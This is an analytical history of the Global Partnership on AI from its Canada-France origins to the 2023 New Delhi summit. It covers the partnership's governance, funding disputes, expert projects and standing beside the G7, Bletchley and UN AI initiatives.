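# The Debate over the Global Partnership on AI's Future at the 2023 New Delhi Summit

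## How the Global Partnership on AI was set up, 2018–2022

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI, pronounced "gee-pay") is an intergovernmental body in which governments and outside experts work together on practical AI projects. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it in June 2020, and by 2023 it had 29 members. It makes no laws and joining creates no legal obligations, but members must support the shared values set out in the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD, a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich countries, houses GPAI's secretariat.

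When GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi in December 2023, the agreement behind its secretariat was about to expire and members had not settled what should follow. Seven months later, GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work. Many of the members' disagreements in those months, including those over money and the role of the experts, stemmed from choices that Canada, France and the United States made between 2018 and 2020.

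### A climate panel for AI

The Global Partnership on AI began as a Canadian and French idea. Two ministers set it out on 7 June 2018, just before that year's G7 summit, in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They wanted an "international study group" of government experts, scientists, companies and civil society. The group would have a small permanent staff, work independently, and assess what researchers knew about AI and its consequences.

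That December the two countries named the group the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported in January 2020 that it was modeled on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The climate panel's scientists assess published research and do none of their own for the panel. Governments approve the summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later. The mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published for the AI panel was similar. The panel would "conduct analysis in order to guide AI policy development" and write reports and assessments at its members' request. It would cover a very wide range of subjects, from scientific advances and economic change to human rights, geopolitics and cultural diversity.

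Canada chaired the G7 in 2018 and France in 2019, which gave the two sponsors consecutive years to promote the plan. France said that by May 2019 every G7 country except the United States was interested, as were the EU, India and New Zealand. At the Biarritz summit that August, Canada and France formally proposed the body under a new name, the Global Partnership on AI.

### Why the United States stayed out, and why it joined

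American officials had two objections. Lynne Parker, then the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group could be "too heavy-handed" and might hold back the technology. She also thought it would repeat work already under way at the OECD, which had a network of AI experts and had adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. The principles set out five values for the responsible use of AI, including transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments. More than 40 countries had endorsed them, including the United States, and Parker did not find them too restrictive.

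The United States was the only G7 country openly holding out, but it was not the only one with doubts. Japan, which was chairing GPAI three years later, was not yet taking part in the negotiations in November 2019. Koichi Akaishi, a Japanese vice minister, said in Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) that this was because the idea was "not so clear".

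The American position changed in May 2020, and officials publicly cited China as the reason. In Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020), the chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, called the partnership an important check on China's approach to AI and compared it to American efforts to contain Chinese 5G equipment. An administration op-ed in the Wall Street Journal, excerpted in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), also argued that democracies should shape the technology before authoritarian governments did.

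Kratsios told the Associated Press that a year of negotiation and changes to the group's scope had persuaded the United States to join (*US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, Daily Excelsior). US officials had worked to make clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". The OECD Principles also became the common basis for membership, which answered the complaint about a rival framework.

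The new name was in use more than eight months before the United States joined. A Canadian press release of 6 September 2019, Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019), already used it and listed the old name as former. The dates therefore do not support Andrew Wyckoff's claim, in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), that American membership led to the change because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. Canada and France may well have dropped the word "panel" in the hope of persuading the United States to join.

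Wyckoff's article matters for the rest of this history, and he is not a neutral party. Andrew Wyckoff ran the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation for more than a decade, until he retired in July 2023, and he oversaw the creation of its working party on AI. He watched GPAI take shape from close by. He was also writing two months after the announcement of a merger that brought GPAI into his former organisation's AI work, and he favours that merger. He blames GPAI's troubles on its structure, its unstable budget and its unclear mission, and he expects the merger to repair all three, a forecast he made too early to have any results behind it. (He also dates both G7 presidencies a year too early, with Canada's in 2017 and France's in 2018.)

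GPAI launched on 15 June 2020. Its founders were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they said they aimed to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" through research and applied work.

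GPAI's mandate had changed a great deal since the 2018 plan, and American entry had narrowed it. Canada and France's design for running the body, however, had hardly changed since autumn 2019. The blueprint that Science|Business described that November, before the United States joined, already included a council of ministers, a steering committee, an assembly of experts, four working groups, centres in Montreal and Paris, and the OECD as secretariat. GPAI launched with all of these.

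### The structure in 2023

The rules in force at the time of the New Delhi summit were GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which members approved in Tokyo in November 2022. They provided for the following bodies.

| Body | Who sat on it | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial Council | Ministers or their deputies from every member, once a year | Admitted new members, approved themes and new support centres |
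| Executive Council | Officials from every member, three times a year | Approved the budget and the yearly work plan, appointed experts |
| Steering Committee | Six government and six expert representatives | Turned project proposals into a work plan |
| Multistakeholder Experts Group | About 150 unpaid outside experts | Proposed themes, reviewed outputs, wrote an annual report |
| Four working groups | Members of the experts group | Proposed and ran projects |
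| Expert Support Centres | Staff in Montreal and Paris | Supported the experts and their projects |
| Secretariat | Staff at the OECD in Paris | Supported the two councils and the Steering Committee |

The working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* reported in 2020 that the Montreal centre handled the first two and the Paris centre the other two. The Montreal centre is known as CEIMIA, and the Paris centre is part of Inria, France's national institute for computer science.

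Each year one member served as lead chair and hosted the summit, supported by the previous and next chairs. In 2023 these were Japan, France and India. The three chairs held half of the six government seats on the Steering Committee. The Executive Council chose the governments for two more and reserved the last for an emerging or developing country. The other seats went to the chair of the experts group and one representative each for science, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations.

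A contested decision on the committee needed a two-thirds majority, or eight votes when all twelve seats were filled, so neither governments nor experts could pass a measure alone. This parity was unusual for an intergovernmental body, but it applied only within the committee. The committee sent its work plan to the Executive Council, where only governments voted.

Setting up a GPAI project took roughly a year of paperwork. A working group proposed it, the Steering Committee added it to the work plan, and the Executive Council approved the plan. At least three experts then led the work and sent drafts to both bodies for comment. The full experts group reviewed the result before it went to the Council. Every publication carried a notice that GPAI was separate from the OECD and that the publication's contents did not reflect the OECD's views.

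The staff were divided in the same way. The secretariat could organise meetings and coordinate procedure, but the terms kept it out of the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work, which were the centres' responsibility. Governments therefore dealt mostly with the secretariat's staff, while experts dealt mostly with the centres' staff.

Wyckoff thinks this was the central design mistake. He argues that Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, and treated the OECD's hosting as a legal and administrative convenience. Because their two centres oversaw all the substantive work, other members thought the founders were in control and felt little ownership. Institutes elsewhere, and the OECD itself, had no clear way to contribute.

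The written rules were more open than he suggests. The OECD had a standing invitation to every working group, and the Executive Council could assign a project to a national AI institute in any member country. In practice, this second option came late. Alan Paic, the head of the secretariat, still described the national institutes' support as largely in the future in October 2023, at IGF's *Open Forum #111 GPAI* (2023), a session of the UN's annual Internet Governance Forum.

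### Advice on policy, or tools to carry it out

Wyckoff considers the confusion over mission the most damaging of the three faults. By his account, experts joined believing they would recommend AI policy and take part in international policymaking. The United States and some large European countries held from the outset that policy and norms were a matter for government officials with formal mandates, meeting in places like the OECD and the European Commission. They thought GPAI should supply practical technical tools to help carry out those officials' decisions, a role summed up in the slogan "from policy to practice".

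There were arguments for and against this limit. Governments, unlike appointed experts, answer to voters, the OECD was already doing the policy work, and the United States would probably have stayed out without the limit. But the sponsors had spent two years describing a climate panel for AI, and people who volunteer their time usually want some influence over decisions. The limit is also hard to apply in practice, because an expert who builds a tool for detecting AI-generated text will soon have a view on whether the law should require one.

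The 2022 terms formally settled the matter in the governments' favor. Under paragraph 7, GPAI works on applying AI and putting the OECD Principles into effect "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", whereas under the 2018 mandate the panel's analysis was meant to guide AI policy.

Yet the members kept some of the older ambition in the text. Two paragraphs earlier, it tasks GPAI with assessing scientific, technical and socio-economic information on AI's impacts on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", along with options for "adaptation and mitigation". This repeats the climate panel's description of its own role almost word for word. Projects could also "help inform" members' policymaking, and experts could make practical recommendations. An official and an expert who disagreed about GPAI's purpose could therefore both have cited the same page.

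It is harder to establish how many of the experts felt misled. Wyckoff reports frustration and "a dearth of useful outputs" but names no one who complained. Inma Martinez, who chaired the experts group in 2023, was cheerful about its work at the IGF session. She said the Council had asked for solutions that members could put to use, and that this set GPAI apart from other AI initiatives. As a chair speaking in public, she had reasons to sound content, but by then the most senior expert was describing the job in the governments' terms.

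Wyckoff adds that the OECD filled the gap in the meantime with a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and work on tracking AI incidents, and that experts who wanted results gradually turned to it. The list is accurate, though his own directorate produced most of the work on it.

### Who paid for what

GPAI had no single budget. In principle, all members shared the secretariat's costs equally. Members were to commit their voluntary contributions before the year began, and the Council could grant exceptions.

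None of this money could go to the two centres, which GPAI (2024), a concept note for the merger, describes as "nationally funded". Canada's federal government promised the Montreal centre up to C$10 million over five years, on top of C$5 million from Quebec. When GPAI launched, the other 14 members had not yet disclosed what they would contribute.

The experts were unpaid, but their projects were a separate expense, requiring researchers, workshops and contractors. Paic said in 2023 that France and Canada had historically provided the baseline funding. Other members and outside partners could contribute money or in-kind help to individual projects. If the planned support was significant, the centre had to notify the Executive Council and the Steering Committee in advance, and a single member's objection was enough to block it.

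If Germany had wanted to pay for a project on data governance, the natural recipient would have been the centre in Montreal, which Canadian governments had created and financed. Wyckoff calls it "nearly impossible" for one government to give another government money in this way. He does not explain why, but accountability is presumably one obstacle, since a ministry must answer at home for its grants and has little control over a public body abroad. Paying an international organisation such as the OECD is easier because governments already contribute to it under financial rules they have agreed together.

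The two founders therefore continued to pay most of the project costs. The terms of membership made this worse, because members had joined on the understanding that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind, and some did not foresee that GPAI would need regular funding at all. Wyckoff links the resulting uncertainty to frequent staff turnover and a loss of early momentum.

He advises anyone planning a new international body to secure at least US$5 to 7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, or US$25 to 35 million in all. He shows no calculation, so the figure is best taken as a rule of thumb from someone who managed such budgets. By comparison, Canada and Quebec together gave Montreal at most C$3 million a year (a little over US$2 million at the time), which supported one centre with half of the working groups.

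The 2022 terms gave governments a way to fund projects without paying a foreign centre in Montreal or Paris. They allowed for a common pool of seed money that any government could contribute to and the secretariat would hold under OECD rules. The pool could not open until the Executive Council had written procedures for it. In October 2023, two months before the New Delhi summit, Paic still described the pool as a future plan.

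## New AI forums and the expert groups' record in 2023

While GPAI's members were still working out how to pool their project money, governments opened three new venues for talks on AI. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year heads of government were discussing generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. The G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. The UN Secretary-General appointed an advisory body on 26 October, and the United Kingdom held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the following week. GPAI and the three new venues compared as follows when GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi in mid-December.

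| Forum | Who took part | Highest level | Main subject | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI | 28 countries and the EU, with about 150 experts | Ministers | Applying AI responsibly | Expert reports, tools and pilots |
| Hiroshima AI Process | G7 countries and the EU | Heads of government | Conduct of advanced AI developers | Principles and a voluntary code |
| Bletchley summit | 28 countries, including China, and the EU, with companies and researchers | Heads of government | Safety risks of the most capable models | Declaration, testing plan, plan for a science report |
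| UN advisory body | 39 people from 33 countries | Individuals chosen by the Secretary-General | How the world should govern AI | None yet |

### What the newer forums wanted from GPAI

Japan chaired both the G7 and GPAI in 2023, and one official at its communications ministry, Yoichi Iida, worked on both. At the October IGF session he said Japan wanted closer links between GPAI and other international work. This probably explains why GPAI appears in all the main statements of the Hiroshima AI Process.

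The G7 leaders gave GPAI a limited part in their talks on generative AI from the start. Meeting in Hiroshima in May, they told their ministers to open the talks in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. They encouraged organisations such as the OECD to consider policy analysis, and GPAI to run practical projects.

On 7 September 2023 the G7's digital ministers, joined online by both organisations, published ten draft principles for developers of advanced AI. On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed a final set of eleven, along with a voluntary code of conduct. Under the principles, developers should look for risks before and after release, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, and share information about incidents.

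The G7 ministers completed the framework on 1 December. It consisted of an OECD report on generative AI, the principles, the code, and a set of joint projects. The ministers credited the OECD report as an input to the principles and the code, while GPAI contributed to the projects. One of these was the Global Challenge, a programme with the OECD, UNESCO and others to find and test ideas for countering disinformation. In October Paic, of GPAI's secretariat, was still appealing for partners to join it. The ministers also welcomed projects that a planned GPAI centre in Tokyo would support. The United States had wanted much the same division of labour for GPAI in 2020, and it kept GPAI away from the texts that attracted most attention.

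The Bletchley summit covered a narrower subject and included a wider range of countries. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU agreed to work together on the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and developers losing control of their systems. The countries that backed the declaration included China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, none of which belonged to GPAI.

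A smaller group met on the second day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists eleven governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that agreed on a plan for safety testing. Governments would build up their ability to evaluate new models, and companies would support independent tests. China is not on the list, but all eleven governments were founders of GPAI.

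GPAI's loss of attention is hard to blame on its limited membership. Eleven of its fifteen founders made their agreement elsewhere, and they met without China there too. One likely reason is that GPAI could not bring in the companies. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) names one expert from OpenAI and none from the other nine firms, not counting an expert from LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns.

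The governments at Bletchley also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. GPAI still had much the same task under its terms of reference, left over from the 2018 plan, but the UK commissioned a new group to write the report.

GPAI was one of seven multilateral organisations that the UK Government listed as attending the AI Safety Summit, and the government had promised beforehand to build on the work of GPAI and other bodies. In the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the hosts commended GPAI's applied research and hoped the science report would complement its work. These statements were courtesies and gave GPAI no task. The summit's declaration does not name GPAI and refers only to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". The participants list for the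 next summit, the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes the OECD and the UN but not GPAI.

The UN body had the broadest claim to represent the world, but by mid-December it had produced the least. The UN chose its 39 members from more than 2,000 nominations, and they served in a personal capacity, so they could not commit their governments. Their interim report came out on 21 December 2023, a week after the New Delhi summit ended, so ministers at the summit knew who sat on the body, but it had not yet published its proposals.

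When it announced the report, the UN set out functions for a possible new institution, from regular assessments of the state of AI to binding rules on accountability. It argued that many communities had been "largely missing" from earlier discussions, a criticism that applied to both GPAI and the G7. The announcement included no role for GPAI, though the UN favoured a network that would use existing institutions.

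None of the three newer forums ran long projects with unpaid experts, so GPAI still had a distinct role in principle. But the G7 and the UK had engaged heads of government on the AI question that worried those leaders most in 2023, and GPAI's standing depended on how well its experts could respond to it.

### The experts' response to generative AI

Martinez, the experts' chair, wrote in the GPAI annual report that American officials had raised generative AI with the experts early and wanted a quick analysis of how it would add to existing problems. In January 2023 she called together the two support centres and the working groups' co-chairs, and proposed a "town hall" where members could question the experts directly. It took place on 15 May.

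A request for a quick analysis had led to a meeting. Martinez explained that the group had been able to react because she had a direct relationship with one member government. She asked for a regular procedure for experts to alert members to new developments. After three years of operation, GPAI evidently had none that worked quickly.

At the town hall, members asked about copyright, personal data, legal liability and ways to tell AI-generated content from human work. Some wanted a definition of generative AI. The experts recommended giving scientists and developers better access to resources, so that companies would not be the only ones shaping the technology.

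The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima four days after the town hall, and the experts described the leaders' call for practical projects as a follow-up to the town hall. This is doubtful, because the G7's digital ministers had already discussed AI governance on 29–30 April and governments usually negotiate a summit text well in advance. A simpler explanation for the call is that Japan chaired both the G7 and GPAI.

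At the IGF session in October, Martinez matched GPAI's projects to a list of G7 concerns. In her letter in the annual report, she wrote that the experts had responded to every point, with 18 "solutions" for ten areas. Earlier in the letter she claimed less, writing that the experts had noticed they already had work under way on some of the concerns. The ten areas appear to be the ten draft principles of September, since the first two areas she read out at the session closely match the first two principles.

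Those principles were instructions for developers on matters such as testing and security. A GPAI project could address the same subject without helping any developer comply. For instance, the principle about using AI for the world's greatest challenges is broad enough to cover GPAI's project on AI for small farms. The exercise usefully showed that GPAI's subjects overlapped with the G7's, but not that its projects met the G7's needs.

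The town hall's most concrete result was a plan for Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), which would be the first GPAI project to involve all four working groups. A dedicated team would work on aspects of generative AI that the groups did not cover, answer members' questions as they arose, and work with companies and innovation labs. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, SAFE was still a proposal awaiting the Council's approval in New Delhi, while the G7 had gone from its first call for talks to a code of conduct in less than six months.

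Existing projects moved faster because they did not need a new round of approvals. By October the experts had published one report on generative AI and jobs and another on detecting AI-generated content. How quickly they could report on a new subject therefore depended a good deal on whether someone had started a suitable project years before.

### Projects, people and money

The experts reported that they "delivered" 18 projects in 2023. Thirteen projects from that year's plan continued into 2024, so most of the 18 cannot have been finished. "Delivered" seems to have meant that a project produced something during the year.

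On 25 and 26 September members and experts met in Montreal for an Innovation Workshop to plan future work together. Eighty people from 18 countries attended, so at least ten of GPAI's 28 member countries were not represented. Working in teams, the participants identified shared problems, proposed solutions and pitched plans to one another. They came up with 44 initiatives and rated the event 9 out of 10 on average.

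The organisers had planned three tracks, two on generative AI and one on climate change. They cancelled the climate track because too few people were interested, even though GPAI's members had made climate one of their four priorities. Official priorities had evidently not kept up with what the participants wanted to discuss. (A climate project still made it into the plan for 2024, under the title "Saving the Planet".)

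That plan had 25 projects, 12 of them new. Five of the new ones came directly from the workshop, including a scheme to coordinate access to computing power and a way to audit whether AI developers follow safety codes. Another was a "GPAI Academy", which would teach the public about AI through events and five-minute YouTube videos.

The new proposals needed money beyond what Canada and France provided. Read literally, the experts' wording means this was true of all 12, nearly half the plan. The experts invited any interested member to adopt a project, and GPAI's governing bodies had recently agreed on a quicker approval process for this. Much of what the experts hoped to do about generative AI still depended on finding sponsors.

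Academics and Europeans made up much of the group. By its own count, 56% of its 150 members came from science, 21% from industry, 8% from civil society, 7% from international organisations, 6% from government and 2% from trade unions. A third were women. The experts gave no regional percentages, but the annual report's annex lists names and countries. By a rough count, it names about 125 different people, with about half listed under European countries, eleven under Latin America and the Caribbean, seven under the United States and six under African countries.

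Martinez told the IGF session that the European share of experts followed from GPAI's membership, since governments nominate the experts. The experts acknowledged that they needed more people from lower-income countries. A group with six Africans could hardly claim the reach that the UN was promising. It also had few people from the leading AI companies, so it lacked some of the technical knowledge available at Bletchley.

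### The detection proposal, from report to law

The experts' clearest claim to influence concerns a proposal on AI-generated content. It came from a social media governance project that had run since GPAI's first round of projects in 2020, according to *Social Media Governance project* (2025). In July 2023 the project's experts published GPAI's *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (2023). A foundation model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a large AI model that people can adapt to many uses.

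The experts wanted lawmakers to require anyone releasing such a model to the public to show first that they could reliably detect its output. The developer would also have to offer a public tool that people such as teachers and newspaper editors could use to check whether the model had produced all or part of a text or image.

The proposal makes developers responsible for detection because they are best able to provide it. An outsider can only look for telltale patterns, while a developer can build a hidden signal into the output (a watermark) or keep a record of what the model produced. The proposal is weakest for open models, because anyone who downloads one can alter it and remove the watermark, and the developer has no record of what it produces on someone else's computer. A detector for one model also cannot show that a person wrote a suspicious essay, because another model may have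 written it.

Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington, the lead author, kept working on these gaps. In a follow-up paper, he and his colleagues argued for new duties covering open-source generators. They also argued that companies, including media and web search companies, should have to use detectors once they exist.

The proposal was a policy, since it set a legal condition on releasing a product, although Martinez presented it at the IGF session as a piece of technology, "Not a policy, not a framework." The governments had said that GPAI was not mainly for this kind of work, yet the proposal became one of the group's best-known pieces of work. The report carried the usual notice that it reflected the experts' personal opinions.

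Martinez said that the experts had presented the idea in the European Parliament and the US Congress. In the annual report, she wrote that governments had incorporated some of the group's work into "Executive Orders and AI directives", but she did not name any order, directive or clause.

The most likely candidates are President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act, though neither matches exactly. Biden told the Commerce Department to study ways of labelling and detecting AI-generated content and then write guidance. He did not make detection a condition of release, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Act is closer because it requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form and make it detectable, but it does not mention a public detection tool. It was also not yet law when the experts published their annual report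 in November 2023.

In his talk outline, *New provisions and methods for detecting AI-generated content*, Knott discussed the GPAI argument alongside the Act and the order without claiming that it had led to either. The evidence supports little more than that. Many people were proposing watermarks and labels in 2023, so we can infer little about where a similar clause in a law came from.

GPAI may also have helped to put detection into the G7's draft principles. G7 ministers included watermarking in the draft in September 2023, two months after the GPAI report and at a meeting GPAI attended. By October the wording had changed to "where technically feasible". The principle remained voluntary, so GPAI did not get the requirement its experts had asked for.

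### Were the working groups effective?

Wyckoff also complained in Brookings that GPAI's shortage of useful outputs had made it less visible. GPAI's own leaders had noticed the lack of visibility. Iida told the IGF session that Japan, on taking the chair in late 2022, had identified getting GPAI's message out to the rest of the world as a weakness. Japan responded with GPAI's first ministerial declaration and more than 20 side events for experts at the Tokyo summit. A year later, Martinez still hoped that the proposed academy would raise awareness.

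Wyckoff's claim that there were few useful outputs is harder to judge. He did not go through the projects, and the experts had produced more than he suggests. Two projects, for example, were practical but unlikely to make headlines. One had built an online service to help smaller businesses find suitable AI products, with trial versions in Singapore, Germany and Poland. The other was developing standard contract terms for sharing data and AI models, and held workshops with the Max Planck Institute in Munich and Duke University in the United States.

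The experts did not report whether anyone used these outputs. Their counts of projects, participants and proposed initiatives measure activity, the workshop's grade measures how much people enjoyed it, and the figures for the 2024 plan measure intentions. Their claim about laws concerns effect, but they gave no figure or example that a reader could check. The number of firms that found a product through the online service, or of contracts that adopted the standard terms, would have been a much better answer to Wyckoff than a count of 18 projects.

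The newer forums would also have failed this test in December 2023. The G7 had a code of conduct but no system for monitoring it, and the companies at Bletchley had only just promised to cooperate with testing. But those forums were months old, while GPAI was in its fourth year and asking its members for more money.

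## What the New Delhi summit decided and left open, December 2023

While GPAI's experts were looking for sponsors, its members failed to agree on who should run its secretariat. The OECD hosted the secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France that ended in December 2023. Members spent part of the year negotiating a new one, but the talks "did not conclude successfully", according to GPAI's later concept note for the merger.

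GPAI gave no reasons in the note, but cost alone is unlikely to explain the failure. Each member was contributing EUR 54,000 to the secretariat, apparently every year, which would come to about EUR 1.6 million if all 29 paid. Most of the governments could easily afford their share. When members resumed talks in 2024, they discussed GPAI's objectives, structure and governance, so they had probably disagreed about more than cost.

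Members fell back on a six-month extension of the old arrangement, to 30 June 2024, to give themselves time to agree on a lasting model. In New Delhi, both of GPAI's councils also welcomed a proposal from the chair, which passed from Japan to India at the summit, for a small working group of members to consider how GPAI should be structured. This was the summit's main decision about GPAI's future, and it postponed the choice of a structure. The group had half a year to resolve that question, which was larger than the one members had just failed to settle.

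### What members wanted from GPAI

India had the most ambitious plans for GPAI. At the IGF session on 11 October, Kavita Bhatia of India's IT ministry said her government wanted GPAI to be the point of contact for information, standards and frameworks on AI, "as what WHO has been in the case of health". Her colleague Abhishek Singh hoped it would become "the prime body" on AI.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has 194 member states, a founding treaty and the power to adopt binding regulations. GPAI had no such power, and its terms discouraged it from writing norms. It would have needed a new mandate and many more members to become a WHO for AI.

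India's other idea, sharing resources, fitted the existing mandate better. Singh complained that a few companies and countries held most AI technology. He asked whether members could build shared computing infrastructure and datasets for research, and let other countries copy the solutions they developed together. He expected low- and middle-income countries to gain a lot from uses such as detecting tuberculosis.

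Paic, the head of the secretariat, supported the plan. He said public research was far behind that of the large companies, partly because each country spent its money separately, and that national AI institutes could pool data and computing power through GPAI.

GPAI had not yet opened even its planned pool of seed money for projects, and the secretariat's annual budget would have covered only a small fraction of one large AI training run. The plan was more realistic if members opened computers they already owned to foreign researchers, but that required each government to say how much computer time it would give, and to whom.

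Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the summit on 12 December with proposals that went well beyond applied projects. The Hindu reported that he asked whether countries could create a standard global curriculum for AI education and set standards to prepare people for a future shaped by AI. He also raised the idea of watermarking AI products and warned that terrorists could get hold of AI tools.

Japan wanted to build on what GPAI already had. Iida told the IGF session that the partnership's strength was its "expert-led structure" and that governments should support the experts' projects. Japan had therefore proposed a third Expert Support Centre, in Tokyo, and he said the Executive Council had generally welcomed the idea. The centre still needed approval from GPAI's ministers and from Japan's own government.

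By the end of the summit, the French minister for digital affairs, Jean-Noël Barrot, had congratulated Japan on its decision to set up the centre, which would belong to NICT, Japan's national institute for communications technology. A third government would help support the experts, which reduced GPAI's dependence on Canada and France. But the Tokyo centre would follow the same model as those in Montreal and Paris, so other members still had no easy way to share the cost.

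Barrot made the most specific proposal about GPAI's future. He said at a press conference that ministers had discussed the partnership's future and would discuss in the coming months how to "pool some of our expert resources with that of the OECD" (France Alumni India, *Visit of Jean-Noël Barrot to India*, 2023). He expected this to extend GPAI's reach and improve its solutions.

This was a notable change for France, if Wyckoff is right that it had originally wanted an independent institution. But Barrot mentioned only the experts and did not propose merging the governing bodies or budgets.

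Closer ties with the OECD also suited some members better than others. Six of GPAI's 28 member countries did not belong to the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. India, the new chair, hoped to lead a world body for AI but had no vote in the OECD, which France wanted to work with.

Jonathan Camrose, the UK's minister for AI, called GPAI "a really important part" of making AI safe but thought its machinery might need "a little bit of adjustment", according to Lokmat Times' *AI has many use cases but safety is key* (2023). He said everyone was working on that but did not name a change he wanted.

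Neither the United States nor Canada appears to have published a statement of its own from New Delhi, although both adopted the declaration. Six weeks earlier, after the Bletchley summit, the Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023) had listed the launch of GPAI among Canada's achievements, but that is little evidence of what Canada wanted next. The lack of statements matters because Canada was one of GPAI's two main funders and the United States had done the most to keep GPAI out of policymaking.

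### What the ministers agreed

Ministers met for four and a half hours on 13 December and unanimously approved GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023). Its 14 paragraphs contain nothing about the hosting agreement, the extension or the working group. The secretariat appears once, in a list of bodies that the ministers thanked.

Most of what the ministers wrote about GPAI's purpose was consistent with its existing terms. Paragraph 6 describes its role as addressing current AI issues, including generative AI, "through applied AI projects". In paragraph 9 they made sustainable agriculture a new theme, to raise yields, cope with droughts and floods, and include farm workers.

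In paragraph 7, members supported India's intention to back projects on fairer access to computing, datasets, algorithms and software. Any sharing would have to comply with intellectual property and data protection law. This gave India the political support it had asked for, but did not oblige any member to contribute datasets or computing time.

In paragraph 13, the most ambitious, the ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity" as an initiative for practical approaches to AI. They also wanted to make it a "nodal initiative" with a key role in global cooperation on AI "innovation and governance". In Indian government usage, a nodal agency leads and coordinates the others. A reader in Ottawa or Washington could take the phrase to mean one node in a network, which is a much smaller claim. The ambiguity, intended or not, helped India and the more cautious members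 accept the same sentence.

The word "independent" was just as open to interpretation. GPAI already had its own councils and experts, but its secretariat was housed at the OECD, and on the day ministers approved the word, France was talking about pooling experts with the OECD. GPAI could have shared experts with the OECD and still kept its own name and councils. The ministers did not define how much independence they meant and left that to the working group.

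The ministers were no more precise about money. In paragraph 5 they promised to make projects sustainable by "undertaking the adoption of relevant projects", in line with each country's own circumstances and priorities. The experts had been asking for this, but the ministers named no project or sum, and a government that found nothing relevant to its priorities could keep the promise without adopting any project. Neither SAFE, the experts' proposed project on generative AI, nor the pool of seed money appears in the text.

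In paragraph 11, members said they would continue to publicise GPAI's outputs and help people adopt them "wherever feasible". They set no measure of adoption, so nobody could have checked a year later whether it had increased.

The ministers were generous to GPAI when they described the work of other forums. In paragraph 12 they acknowledged "GPAI's contribution to the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process", then named the Bletchley Declaration and a declaration by the G20 group of large economies. The sentence can mean that GPAI contributed to all three texts, or that it contributed only to the first and the others are listed as further signs of progress. The second reading is easier to defend for the Bletchley Declaration, which does not mention GPAI.

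Paragraph 13 adds that GPAI should work more with the G20, the G7, the OECD, UNESCO and other UN bodies, to find synergies and avoid duplication. The ministers did not single out the OECD, say which work they considered duplicated, or say who should give it up, although the United States had complained about overlap with the OECD since before GPAI existed.

### Two declarations in six weeks

The New Delhi declaration differs mainly in emphasis from the Bletchley Declaration, which focused on the most capable models. GPAI's ministers listed as risks disinformation, unemployment, a lack of transparency and fairness, weak protection for personal data and intellectual property, and threats to human rights and democracy. They mentioned "advanced AI systems" but none of the catastrophic dangers that had worried the governments at Bletchley.

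They also wrote much more about access, meaning who gets to use and build AI at all, and they treated a shortage of computing power or data in poorer countries as a problem to address through international cooperation.

Different participants cannot explain most of this, because 18 of GPAI's 29 members, counting the EU, had also backed the Bletchley Declaration. The hosts and the purpose of each meeting mattered more. Britain had called a summit about safety, while India was promoting AI for farming, health care and public services. After Bletchley, India's minister of state for IT, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had already warned against demonising the technology (Das, 2023, *Don't demonize AI, says minister after UK summit*, Mint). The two agendas were compatible, since a country could want both safer models and a fairer share of them. But Bletchley had backed its concern for safety with a specific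 task, testing new models, while GPAI's ministers had only encouraged projects.

### What Indian ministers told reporters

India's account of the result went further than the declaration's text. At a press briefing with Barrot, Camrose and Japan's vice minister Hiroshi Yoshida, Chandrasekhar said the declaration promised to put GPAI at the "front and centre of shaping the future of AI", and that members had agreed to give it a central role in AI governance, according to Outlook India's *Member Nations Unanimously Adopt New Delhi Declaration in Global Partnership on AI* (2023). He said members would work out broad principles and guardrails over the next few months and might hold a mid-term meeting to discuss them.

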